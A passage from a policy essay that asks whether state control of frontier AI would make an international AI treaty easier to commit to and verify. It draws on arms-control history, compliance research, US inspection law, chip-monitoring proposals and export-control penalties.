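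AI also resembles biology in that the forbidden work looks like the permitted work. Biopreparat could pass for a pharmaceutical organization because vaccines and weapons require much of the same equipment. A training run above the cap uses the same chips and engineers as one below it. Satellite photographs can show the large data centres needed for frontier training, but not what the computers inside are doing. Such photographs were nearly enough to prove the violation in the case of the Krasnoyarsk radar, because its position and the direction it faced were themselves the violation.

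There may also be less time to detect violations of an AI treaty. The violations that stayed hidden for five years did little enough damage to the ozone layer that it could be made up later, but a forbidden AI model might serve its purpose within a year.

If a treaty required governments to delete a dangerous model, the closest precedent would be the toxin that the CIA kept after President Nixon ordered such stocks destroyed. A finished model fits on a few storage drives. An official who thought it too valuable to lose, or who believed the order was meant for another agency, could put a copy in a safe. Satellites could not detect the copy, and the president who had announced the model's deletion might believe it was gone.

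## Whether a government that controls everything makes more credible promises

A rival has reason to rely on a government's promise to limit frontier AI only if that government can carry it out and would lose something by breaking it. People often confuse these conditions because a powerful government looks reliable. A president who can order every developer to stop can carry out a treaty, but the promise is weak if the same president can order them to start again without anyone's consent and with little to lose. In Putnam's terms, the power to give orders prevents involuntary defection, but only the prospect of a serious loss discourages voluntary defection.

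State control gives a government more power to carry out a treaty, but it may also reduce the consequences of breaking one. Economic historians and political scientists have studied this trade-off in kings, presidents and party leaders. Their work was not written with AI in mind, so applying it here takes some inference.

### Why a ruler might gain from limits

In 1604 and 1605 the English Crown borrowed £111,891, supposedly for one year. In December 1609 it still owed £20,363. The Stuart kings obtained most of their loans by threats and never repaid them on the original terms. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements, and Parliament represented people with wealth to protect. Government borrowing then rose more than tenfold in nine years. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) concludes that lenders trusted the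 Crown more because it could no longer break its agreements on its own authority.

A ruler can also try to earn trust by behaving well, since a king who wants to borrow next year has a reason to repay this year. North and Weingast thought this usually failed in the end, because a king who is losing a war cares much less about next year.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that keeping a treaty is worth 1 a year to a government, while cheating is worth 10 at once but ends the treaty. If the government values each year's benefits at 95% of the previous year's, keeping the treaty is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so it complies. If a crisis lowers that figure to 50%, keeping the treaty is worth only 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so it cheats. A leader who thinks that AI will decide which country dominates the world may give future benefits as little weight as a king at war does, and a good reputation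 would then be little protection against cheating.

Historians dispute the English example. Critics argue that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688, and that neither interest rates on government debt nor the protection of property improved sharply afterwards. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, still treats constitutional reform as central but points to different reforms.

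A more serious problem for the comparison is that Parliament had its own reasons to protect lenders. China has no representatives in the US Congress, so American legislators would hold a president to an AI treaty only if they or their voters wanted it kept.

### Who has to agree

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) defines a "veto player" as any person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. A US law normally needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. Policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart.

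A veto player who wants the same things as the others makes no difference. A French president from the same camp as the parliamentary majority rarely blocks it, but François Mitterrand refused to sign a hostile majority's decrees and forced it to pass ordinary laws instead. By this reasoning, the director of a state AI project adds no credibility to the president's promise if the president can dismiss the director. A private developer's board could add some, because it has its own interests. It could not stop the president from openly leaving a treaty, but it could refuse to take part in a secret violation.

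Tsebelis does not treat stability as good in itself, since it also protects bad policies. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the standard view that countries with more veto players are better at keeping commitments and worse at adapting.

An AI treaty's compute cap would have to keep falling. If Congress had to approve every reduction, its veto players, the actors able to block a bill, could leave the treaty with an outdated cap. If the cap fell automatically unless Congress and the president agreed to suspend the reduction, the same veto players would protect the treaty by making a suspension harder to pass.

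### Punishment at home

A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down may look weak or incompetent at home. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) calls this political damage "audience costs". Rivals have more reason to believe a threat when backing down would damage the leader who made it. Fearon expected democracies to send clearer signals than autocracies because democratic leaders face stronger domestic audiences.

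Fearon was writing about military crises, but something similar may apply to treaties. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010) describes survey experiments by Michael Tomz in which people were much more likely to oppose a policy when told that it violated international law. However, people who oppose a policy in a survey do not necessarily vote against the leader responsible for it, and clear historical cases of a public punishing a leader for backing down are hard to find.

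Autocrats can face audience costs too. Senior Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and Argentina's military junta ousted three of its own leaders between 1976 and 1983. In disputes after the Second World War, countries resisted threats from single-party states about as rarely as threats from stable democracies, but they resisted threats from personal dictators more often. A dictator who controls the secret police and all senior appointments has little to fear from colleagues. China is hard to classify. The Communist Party has collective bodies that could in principle remove a leader, but Xi Jinping has purged senior generals and no longer faces a limit on presidential terms.

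A domestic audience can punish a treaty violation only if it knows about it. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates audience costs for individual countries and identifies a free press as one factor that matters besides the type of government. A classified state-run project would keep evidence from the press, so a president who secretly violated a treaty could avoid the domestic cost for as long as the violation stayed secret.

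### The Iran nuclear deal

Lisa Martin (2000) argues that legislatures make a country's promises more credible, partly because they debate in the open. If so, a leader who need not consult anyone may not have the advantage in diplomacy. According to Simmons, Martin later found that US presidents typically choose treaties over executive agreements for the commitments they value most, because the harder approval process reassures other countries.

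In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment and accept inspections, and the United States and other powers agreed to lift sanctions. President Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty, which would have required a two-thirds majority. Before the deal was complete, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". In September 2015, 58 of the 100 senators voted to bring a resolution against the deal to a final vote, two short of the 60 needed.

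Congress had not repealed its sanctions on Iran. Obama had suspended many of them through waivers that presidents had to keep renewing, so much of the relief the United States had promised would end if a president stopped renewing them. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits, but on 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the nuclear deal, and it had reimposed the sanctions by November.

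Trump could withdraw from the Iran nuclear deal without anyone else's agreement, and doing so did him little political harm at home. He had campaigned against the deal, so his supporters were more likely to punish him for keeping it. Boeing lost an agreement to sell Iran 80 aircraft, worth about $16.6 billion at list prices, but said it would follow the government's lead. The damage to American credibility appeared later. When President Biden tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no future president would withdraw, and Biden could not give one.

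Iran kept its state-run nuclear programme within the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal for about a year after the United States withdrew. A government with tight control can therefore keep a promise longer than a democracy, at least while it hopes to get something in return.

A treaty might not have held the United States either. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002, after giving six months' notice, without asking Congress. Simmons distinguishes the costs of joining an agreement from the costs of breaking it. A hard ratification fight can show that the current government is sincere, because an insincere one would not bother. But that fight is over by the time a later president wants to leave, so only the cost of breaking the agreement can change the decision.

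A government that planned to race would willingly pay to take over the AI companies, so the high price would be weak evidence of sincerity, although supporters of state control might argue otherwise. Beijing would learn more about Washington's intentions if Washington placed a large share of its advanced chips in joint storage, since a government that intended to cheat would want to keep them.

### What studies of compliance find

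Simmons reports that Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun studied two centuries of alliance treaties and found that about 34% ended in opportunistic violation. Violation was more than twice as likely after a significant change in a member's international power, political institutions or other alliances. A breakthrough in AI could change the balance of power in this way, so a treaty might be most likely to break down when it was most needed.

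Other results vary greatly by subject. Governments comply with about 90% of the rulings of World Trade Organization panels. But Benjamin Valentino and colleagues examined 148 international conflicts between 1900 and 2003 and found that ratifying treaties on the laws of war had no effect on how many civilians armies intentionally killed.

Some evidence suggests that governments under legal limits keep promises better. Between 2002 and 2006, the US pressed other countries to agree never to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, and threatened some with the loss of military aid. Judith Kelley found that countries that had joined the court and had a strong rule of law tended to refuse. Lupu (2015) found that human rights treaties had more effect where legislatures had more power to block the executive.

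Democracies vary in how well they comply with trade agreements, however, and Rickard's *Democratic Differences* links this variation to their electoral systems. States also choose which treaties to join, so a government may comply because it already wanted to do what the treaty required. Lupu tried to correct for this, but Simmons warns that the available methods are highly imperfect.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that high compliance may mean only that treaties require little. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes because it has switched to easier music. SALT II, a US-Soviet arms agreement signed in 1979, let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%, so neither side had to give up much or stood to gain much by cheating.

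Their model of a trade agreement shows why a more demanding treaty needs stronger enforcement. Two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. The threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut. But even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating.

Signatories violated the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which Downs and colleagues considered unusually ambitious, many times. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%, and two American aircraft carriers were nearly 3,000 tons over the 33,000-ton limit. The START treaty is a possible counterexample, because it cut nuclear warheads by about 40% without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues doubted that it was so demanding, since the Soviet system that had built up the arsenals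 was gone.

A treaty that halted frontier AI would be very demanding by this standard, with or without state control, because both countries would have to give up work they badly want to do. The WTO's 90% is therefore a poor guide to how well they would comply.

### Would companies defend a treaty?

Treaties create winners and losers inside each country, and the winners may pressure their government to comply. *Why Comply?* (Dai 2005) argues that whether a government complies depends on how much these groups can affect elections and how much they know about what it is doing. Its main example is the European agreements on acid rain. But Stephen Chaudoin, whose work Duck of Minerva (2013) discusses, points out that people who stand to lose from compliance matter too. Private AI companies might be winners or losers.

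American makers of CFCs opposed regulation for years, but in 1986 their lobby group accepted the idea of international limits, and DuPont, the largest producer, supported them. The companies feared that the US government would otherwise restrict them alone, and DuPont expected to sell substitutes. Downs and colleagues note that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, so the companies' support probably cost them less than it seemed to.

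The American chemical manufacturers' association helped shape the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied the Senate to ratify it in 1997. The convention would restrict trade with countries that did not join, and the industry warned that staying out could cost American companies about $600 million a year in exports. American drug companies, by contrast, opposed a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. The US government rejected the plan in 2001.

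These companies supported limits when the same limits bound their competitors and they could still make money. AI companies have begun to ask for limits on similar terms. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a global pause in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop under the same conditions and each could verify that the others had stopped. It also warned that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

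The next month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said that OpenAI had helped with its wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

A company risks little by supporting a treaty that nobody has written yet. The slowdowns that Amodei and Altman announced in September are stronger evidence of commitment, because a company that slows down risks losing customers. But there is also strong pressure against slowing down. Axios reports that about 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so many investors might want a looser cap.

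A company could both defend a treaty and try to weaken it. A developer that obeyed the cap would want inspectors to catch any competitor that did not, but it might also lobby for a higher cap or an exemption for its own work. The market leader would probably be the treaty's strongest supporter, because a cap would help it stay ahead. A company trying to catch up would have more reason to object.

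Nationalizing AI companies would not necessarily end lobbying, even though it would remove their shareholders. In 1978 the directors of the government weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore met President Carter to argue against a complete ban on nuclear tests. Harold Agnew, the Los Alamos director, later claimed they had changed Carter's mind. The managers of a state-run AI project could similarly tell a president in private that the cap was endangering the country, and no competing company would be there to disagree.

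### Binding a state-run project

An AI treaty mostly requires restraint, so a state-run project could keep the advantage of quick compliance without leaving one person free to violate the treaty. The president, the project's director and an inspector could each have the power to stop a large training run, while starting one would need the consent of all three.

Congress could put this arrangement into law, prohibit spending on any run above the cap and require its own approval for withdrawal from the treaty. In December 2023 it passed a defence law that bars presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested that law in court. A determined White House may also evade a spending ban. In the 1980s, after Congress cut off military aid to the contras, White House staff secretly sent them money from arms sales to Iran.

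Shared control works only if the people who share it want different things. Three officials appointed by the president would protect no better than one. A member chosen by the opposition party would be better, and a foreign inspector better still, because the inspector would represent the other side. Forethought's shutdown switches for partner governments and the joint approvals in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty both use this idea. The director could still run a secret project elsewhere, as a CIA chemist kept a poison that President Nixon had ordered destroyed. The people sharing control would therefore also need to see how the government was using its other chips.

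Leaving the treaty should also carry a penalty. *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (Simmons and Danner, 2009) suggests that letting an outside court prosecute their officials can help some governments commit to reducing violence. The Iran nuclear deal let any of several other parties respond to Iranian violations by starting a process that restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop it. Britain, France and Germany started this process in 2025. The deal had no comparable penalty for an American withdrawal.

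Trade law has a similar default. Under the rules that created the WTO, members may retaliate against a country that ignores a ruling unless every member objects, as Downs and colleagues describe. But since 2019 the United States has kept the WTO's appeals body from working by blocking the appointment of judges, so a powerful country can still disable an automatic penalty that depends on its cooperation.

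Later penalties may not deter a government that expects a forbidden model to make it dominant. Taking something of value in advance would be safer. Each country could keep part of its advanced chips in a neutral country, under joint guard, and lose them if it withdrew from the treaty or barred inspectors. This would work only if the chips it kept at home were too few to finish a forbidden training run before the other side could respond.

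## Whether government-run sites are easier to monitor

Officials of the government that owns a state-run AI project and inspectors from the treaty's other members would both monitor it. The officials can enter a government laboratory whenever they like, but they may be reluctant to punish violations they find there. Foreign inspectors would face fewer legal obstacles at a government site than at a private one, but a president would have more reason to keep them out.

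### When a government regulates itself

Some of the best evidence on how well public bodies obey rules comes from American pollution law. In the United States, governments and companies both run power plants, hospitals and water utilities under the same federal rules. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared the two groups using data on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals covered by the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities covered by the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They used regression models to estimate the effect of ownership, controlling for factors such as a facility's size, its earlier violations and the poverty of the surrounding county.

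| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any clean air violation in a year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious clean air violation in a year | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking water testing and reporting violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for a clean air violation | Almost no difference | No |
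| Fine for a clean air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a drinking water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The differences are modest. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals violated a clean air rule in a typical year, and public ownership raised the chance of a violation by roughly one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the clean air comparison to all types of large facilities, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

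They offer two main explanations. A company can usually pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, whereas a public manager has to persuade politicians to pay for it. Regulators also have less power over public bodies. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to close the US Navy. A public body can also ask legislators for help. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption from Congress.

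The explanation about money applies only partly to AI. A laboratory saves money by obeying a compute cap, but it would need funds for record-keeping and inspection equipment. The widest gap in the study was in testing and reporting, the duties most like record-keeping and inspection. The explanation about weak regulators applies more directly, because a national AI project would resemble the Navy more than a town's water utility. No regulator could credibly threaten to shut it down, and its managers could ask Congress to exempt it from the law implementing the treaty.

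Local governments owned 87% of the public power plants in the study, and the federal government owned only 15 plants. Federal nuclear weapons sites are a closer match for a secret national project than these power plants are. *Regulating Government*, by Davies and Probst, calls the Department of Energy's nuclear sites the worst hazardous waste problems in the country. But these sites handled unusually dangerous material, so their record does not show that private owners would have done better.

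None of this shows whether public ownership makes violations harder to detect, because Konisky and Teodoro could count only the violations that regulators had recorded. They suspect that any bias in the records comes from missing more violations by public bodies than by companies, which would make the true gap larger than the recorded one.

### Inspecting private property

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, so officials generally need consent or a warrant to search a private business. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, which can include trade secrets. Koplow concluded in *Arms Control Inspection* that the United States could carry out many treaty inspections lawfully, but that some would need a warrant and others would be unconstitutional even with one.

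Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors make routine visits to chemical plants, and any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* points out that many of these sites belong to private companies that the government does not control.

Under the US *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, federal officials must first ask a plant's owner to consent to an inspection. The owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the inspection is routine, the officials then ask a judge for an administrative warrant. They do not have to suspect a violation, but they must show that the treaty covers the plant and that inspectors selected it by the agreed procedure. The judge normally hears only the government's side, and must issue the warrant promptly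 if the application meets the requirements. Anyone who then obstructs the inspectors is breaking the law.

For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, meaning evidence that makes a violation reasonably likely. If an AI treaty followed this model, a company could delay a routine inspection of its data centre but probably not prevent one. China might find it harder to get inspectors into an undeclared site in Texas, because an American judge would have to see enough evidence of a violation, and Chinese intelligence might not want to reveal how it got that evidence.

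The Act also limits routine inspections. Most types of plant can receive only one a year. Unless the convention requires it, inspectors may not examine research data, and they may not send samples to a laboratory abroad. Similar limits would badly weaken an AI treaty. A company could start and finish a forbidden training run between two annual visits, and the records of that run would be research data.

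If inspectors leak a company's secrets, the company can sue the US government for compensation. Once the company produces basic evidence of a leak, the government has to disprove the claim. An inspector who copied the weights of a frontier model could therefore cost American taxpayers billions of dollars. Rotunda (1998) argues that compensation can make up for taking property but cannot make an unconstitutional search lawful.

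State control would remove much of this difficulty. A government has no Fourth Amendment rights against itself, so the president could order a state laboratory to admit inspectors. There would be one owner to negotiate with and no shareholders to compensate if a secret leaked, although the country would still have lost the secret. Private contractors on the project would keep their rights, however, and the 1998 Act forbids the government from making companies waive their constitutional rights to win a contract.

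State control makes declared sites easier to enter, but it would not help inspectors enter undeclared private buildings where someone might be hiding chips. The owner of a warehouse in Texas, for example, would have the same rights whether the country's main AI developers were public or private.

Congress could also make inspections easier without taking over companies. The Supreme Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing. Frontier AI might qualify if Congress regulated it heavily enough, though the court has kept the list short.

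### When the government refuses

The president's power to refuse inspections under the 1998 Act is a much greater obstacle than the warrant procedure. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* still allows the president to refuse an inspection of "any facility in the United States" if the inspection may threaten national security. The convention gives governments no such right. A judge can overrule a company that refuses a routine inspection, but the Act sets out no procedure for overruling the president.

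This exception covers private plants as well as public ones, so a president could use a similar clause to protect a favoured AI company. But a state-run project would give the president a better excuse, because much of its work would be classified and it might share computers with the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The president could truthfully say that an inspection would expose military secrets, even if the real purpose of refusing it was to hide a forbidden training run.

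Nuclear inspections show how large a national security exception can become. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect all nuclear material only in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States has voluntarily opened its civilian facilities to the agency, including privately owned power stations, but excludes sites with direct national security significance. China chooses which civilian facilities to offer. In both countries, the agency can inspect some commercial reactors but not the weapons plants.

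The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the recognized nuclear-weapon states' weapons plants from inspection because it lets those states keep their weapons. Public ownership alone does not prevent inspection. Iran's enrichment plants belonged to the state, and the 2015 nuclear deal gave inspectors regular access to them. An AI treaty could explicitly cover government laboratories. Negotiators would have to insist on this before a state-run project became part of the military, because afterwards its managers would probably ask for the same exemption as the nuclear weapons plants.

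Managed access is a compromise between full inspection and refusal. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a few rooms they pick at random. Logging off computers does little to hinder a search for nerve gas, but an AI inspection would need a different arrangement because the evidence is on the computers.

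### Votkinsk and Magna

The United States and the Soviet Union tried managed access at one state-owned plant and one private plant under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each country could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, day and night. The Americans chose the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, a Soviet state factory that had assembled the banned SS-20 missile. The Soviets chose a plant in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules Corporation had made motors for the American Pershing II. The Magna plant was the only US defence plant that Soviet personnel inspected continuously, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

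The inspectors stayed outside the production buildings. At Magna, a two-mile fence surrounded the plant, and 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week. The Soviets patrolled the fence and watched every vehicle that left. Any vehicle large enough to carry the first stage of a Pershing II had to leave by a special road past the Soviet post, where inspectors used a measuring tape to check whether the cargo was more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. They could rule out a banned missile without learning how Hercules made its other rocket motors.

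Some Americans still worried about spying. Senator Orrin Hatch predicted that the Soviet inspectors would be trained intelligence agents and was concerned about other defence companies nearby, according to Deseret News' *Work done 151 Russian inspectors to go home*. The American general in charge of inspections nevertheless praised Hercules for cooperating after a difficult start. Another contractor, General Dynamics, served visiting Soviet inspectors charcoal-broiled swordfish, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment*.

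Monitoring Votkinsk was harder because the plant had also assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. To tell the two missiles apart, the Americans brought an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which measured the second stage of a missile inside its closed railcar. In February 1990 Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and to how the Americans would store its magnetic tapes. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it.

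Americans watched the railcar until 9 March, when the Soviets announced that they were moving it out. The Soviets opened the missile's canister for a visual check, but two more missiles left that day without an X-ray. According to the Federation of American Scientists, US Secretary of State James Baker protested to Soviet Foreign Minister Shevardnadze. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on new procedures, and CargoScan was working by the end of March.

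The private plant was not necessarily the better host. Magna had stopped making Pershing motors in 1987, and the Soviets decided not to install an X-ray machine there, so we do not know how Hercules would have reacted to one. Hercules was also a defence contractor with an important customer to please, which may not be true of an AI company that sells mainly to the public.

More importantly, each government had a practical reason to keep its own site open, whoever owned the plant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes how officials on both sides kept comparing the treatment of inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna. If the Soviets made life difficult for the Americans, their own inspectors in Utah could expect the same. According to DTRA, a US defence agency, the arrangement lasted until 31 May 2001, almost a decade after the Soviet Union dissolved.

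### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart assume that governments play a major part in AI development, and their methods are meant to withstand well-funded states. They examine how inspectors could locate AI chips, confirm that a known data centre was not secretly training a large model, and make sure that test results came from the right model. A government could also use many of these methods to regulate its own companies.

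Inspectors could visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Other countries could also locate new chips by timing their replies to signals from servers around the world. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre and has to go there and back, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. This would show roughly where a chip was without letting anyone into the building, which could suit a military site. But someone who extracted the secret key that a chip uses to identify itself could make a machine elsewhere answer in its place.

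The cameras and signals would work the same way for any owner, but records could be less reliable under state control. A company's chip purchases also appear in its suppliers' records, so its government can check the company's records against theirs. If the same government ran the AI project, the customs service and the national chip register, it could falsify all three sets of records. Other countries would then have to rely on information from chip factories abroad, most importantly those in Taiwan.

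State control would also leave cloud companies, universities and businesses owning large numbers of chips. Since a violator could spread a forbidden run over many sites, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Monitoring would still require a register, though having a single owner for the largest sites would simplify it.

### Checking what the chips did

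Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out what the chips have been used for. If the operator kept records of its computing jobs, a practice called compute accounting, inspectors could check the records by rerunning parts of some jobs and comparing the results. They would do this in a data centre that both countries trusted to keep the code secret. Devices that record traffic between chips or measure the chips' power use could provide further evidence.

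A government would worry about losing its code to a rival army, just as a private developer would worry about losing code to competitors. The technical solution is much the same, but a government has a stronger argument for exempting some work from inspection altogether. It might run weapons simulations or analyse intercepted messages on the same chips, and refuse to let foreign inspectors see those jobs.

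Even a small exemption could defeat a compute cap. At the speed given in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would occupy about 320 H100 chips for a year. If a government could keep secret just 1% of the computing at a site with 100,000 of these chips, it would have the equivalent of 1,000 chips, enough for three such runs a year.

The simplest solution would be to keep military work in separate buildings, but inspectors would still need a way to check that nobody was training a large model there. Scher and Thiergart's preferred method resembles the gate at Magna. Chips that train a model together must exchange a lot of data, while a chip answering text questions sends out very little. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, for example, 128 chips, but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could then answer questions but could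 not efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors would not need to read its code.

This method would let a military site keep its secrets if inspectors could examine the cables and return to check that nobody had changed them. It too would fail if a president refused all physical access.

### Testing the models

A treaty might also limit what models can do, and inspectors would have to test them. A country could cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it used. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a protected part of a chip that accepts only programs both countries have approved. Inspectors could confirm there that the model they were testing was the one in use, without being able to copy it.

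Private ownership helps more at this stage. Companies want to sell their models, so outsiders can test the released versions and compare them with what the developer has declared. Independent organizations such as METR have evaluated models at the request of OpenAI and Anthropic, as Hastings-Woodhouse describes. A state-run project might never release its best model, so foreign inspectors would know only what the official tests revealed. Even those results could be sensitive, since a rival could infer from a high score for finding software flaws what the model could do in a cyberattack.

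But a company can also keep a model for internal use, and outsiders cannot test a model they don't know exists. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is still at an early stage, so inspectors might test the right model and still miss a dangerous ability.

### Machines and people as sources of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to verify an AI treaty. The methods apply to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Three rely on equipment: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that take measurements such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. In principle, each method could reveal a violation that the other five had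 missed.

Monitoring devices work much the same whoever owns the data centre. Who made them and who could have tampered with them matter more, so Baker and colleagues want both sides to examine the devices. A government has more resources for tampering than most companies, but it could lend its experts to a company that was cheating with its approval. The devices would therefore have to withstand a state's efforts whether the site was public or private.

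Ownership matters more for the methods that rely on people. The government could prohibit employees of a state-run project from discussing classified work with foreign interviewers, though they might still risk reporting a violation. Intelligence agencies might also find less evidence. A company leaves traces in job advertisements, electricity contracts and reports to investors, while a government can put a project on a military base and hide its budget. However, a rival's intelligence agencies would probably watch a national AI project more closely than a single company.

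Monitoring equipment depends least on who owns a site, but it is also the least ready method. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around most of it until researchers make substantial progress, whereas interviews and whistleblower programmes need relatively little preparation. If a treaty came into force soon, inspectors would have to rely heavily on interviews and whistleblowers, and secrecy laws could then make a state-run project considerably harder to check.

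### Building the tools before a treaty

A government that wanted the option of a treaty could start developing verification equipment now. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a centralized American AI project includes a separate verification team at one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. She suggests Sandia, which already researches remote sensing and verification. The team might study how to detect secret training runs from their energy use or find undeclared data centres from a distance. The government could also contract Nvidia to help design chips that enforce agreed limits.

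She would keep this team outside the main project so that its members needed less strict security clearances. They could then work with foreign researchers, since every country in a treaty would benefit from equipment that they all trusted. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly worked together in 1988 to test ways to measure underground nuclear explosions. Each let the other's scientists take measurements at its own test site, one of its most secret places.

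Hastings-Woodhouse proposes the verification team as part of a state-run AI project, but the team would not need one. Sandia already belongs to the government, and its researchers could develop and test the equipment in privately owned data centres.

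## How much courts, insiders and markets deter

Inspections and chip records can reveal a violation, but they deter one only if the violator then suffers for it. Opponents of state control say that prosecutors, employees and investors can hurt a private developer but would have little power over a state-run project. The deterrence a treaty would lose under state control therefore depends on how strongly those three groups deter companies now. No company has broken an AI treaty, so the evidence comes from export crimes, accounting fraud and pollution.

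### Fines on technology exporters

US export controls are the closest existing law to a compute cap, because they limit what companies may do with advanced technology to protect national security. Cadence, a Californian maker of chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to breaking them. In February 2015 the US government had blacklisted a Chinese military university whose supercomputers it believed were simulating nuclear explosions. Cadence's export officer told staff the same day that sales to the university would now need a licence. According to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the company and its Chinese subsidiary exported to the university at least 59 more times without a licence. They used an alias for the customer, and staff in China hid its identity from Cadence's compliance staff.

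Cadence's penalties came to just over $140 million, about three times the roughly $45 million it had received for the illegal sales but only about 3% of its 2024 revenue.

Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, paid a larger fine, $252 million, for shipping $126 million worth of machines to a blacklisted Chinese company through South Korea in 2021 and 2022. The fine was twice the value of the shipments, the most the law allowed, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS for Illegally Exporting* (2026). The employees responsible no longer work for the company. TrendForce reported that, according to Applied Materials, the Justice Department and the securities regulator had closed their own investigations without taking action.

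Suppose half of the $126 million was profit. A company that expected to gain $63 million and risked a $252 million fine should have obeyed the law if it put the chance of being caught above 25%. The same formula would not work for a compute cap, because a training run has no sale price. If a forbidden model were worth $10 billion to its developer and the chance of discovery were 50%, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion to deter the developer. California's AI safety law, SB 53, limits fines to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue, or up to $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion in revenue.

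Punishment might also come long after a forbidden model had served its purpose. Cadence pleaded guilty four years after its last illegal transfer, and Applied Materials settled about four years after its shipments.

Prison may deter executives better than a fine, because their company cannot serve the sentence for them. But in the recent chip cases, the people facing prison have mostly been traders and owners of smaller firms. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), the Department of Justice announced charges against a Californian technology company's owner, accused of sending servers with AI chips to China. In a case involving the server maker Super Micro, a broker has pleaded guilty and a company co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips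 to China*.

CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that penalties are rising and that Congress may raise them further. But if the charges in the $300 million case are true, the existing penalties did not stop a very large smuggling operation. To deter violations, a treaty's penalties would have to be much larger, be imposed sooner and fall on named executives.

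### Why governments rarely prosecute themselves

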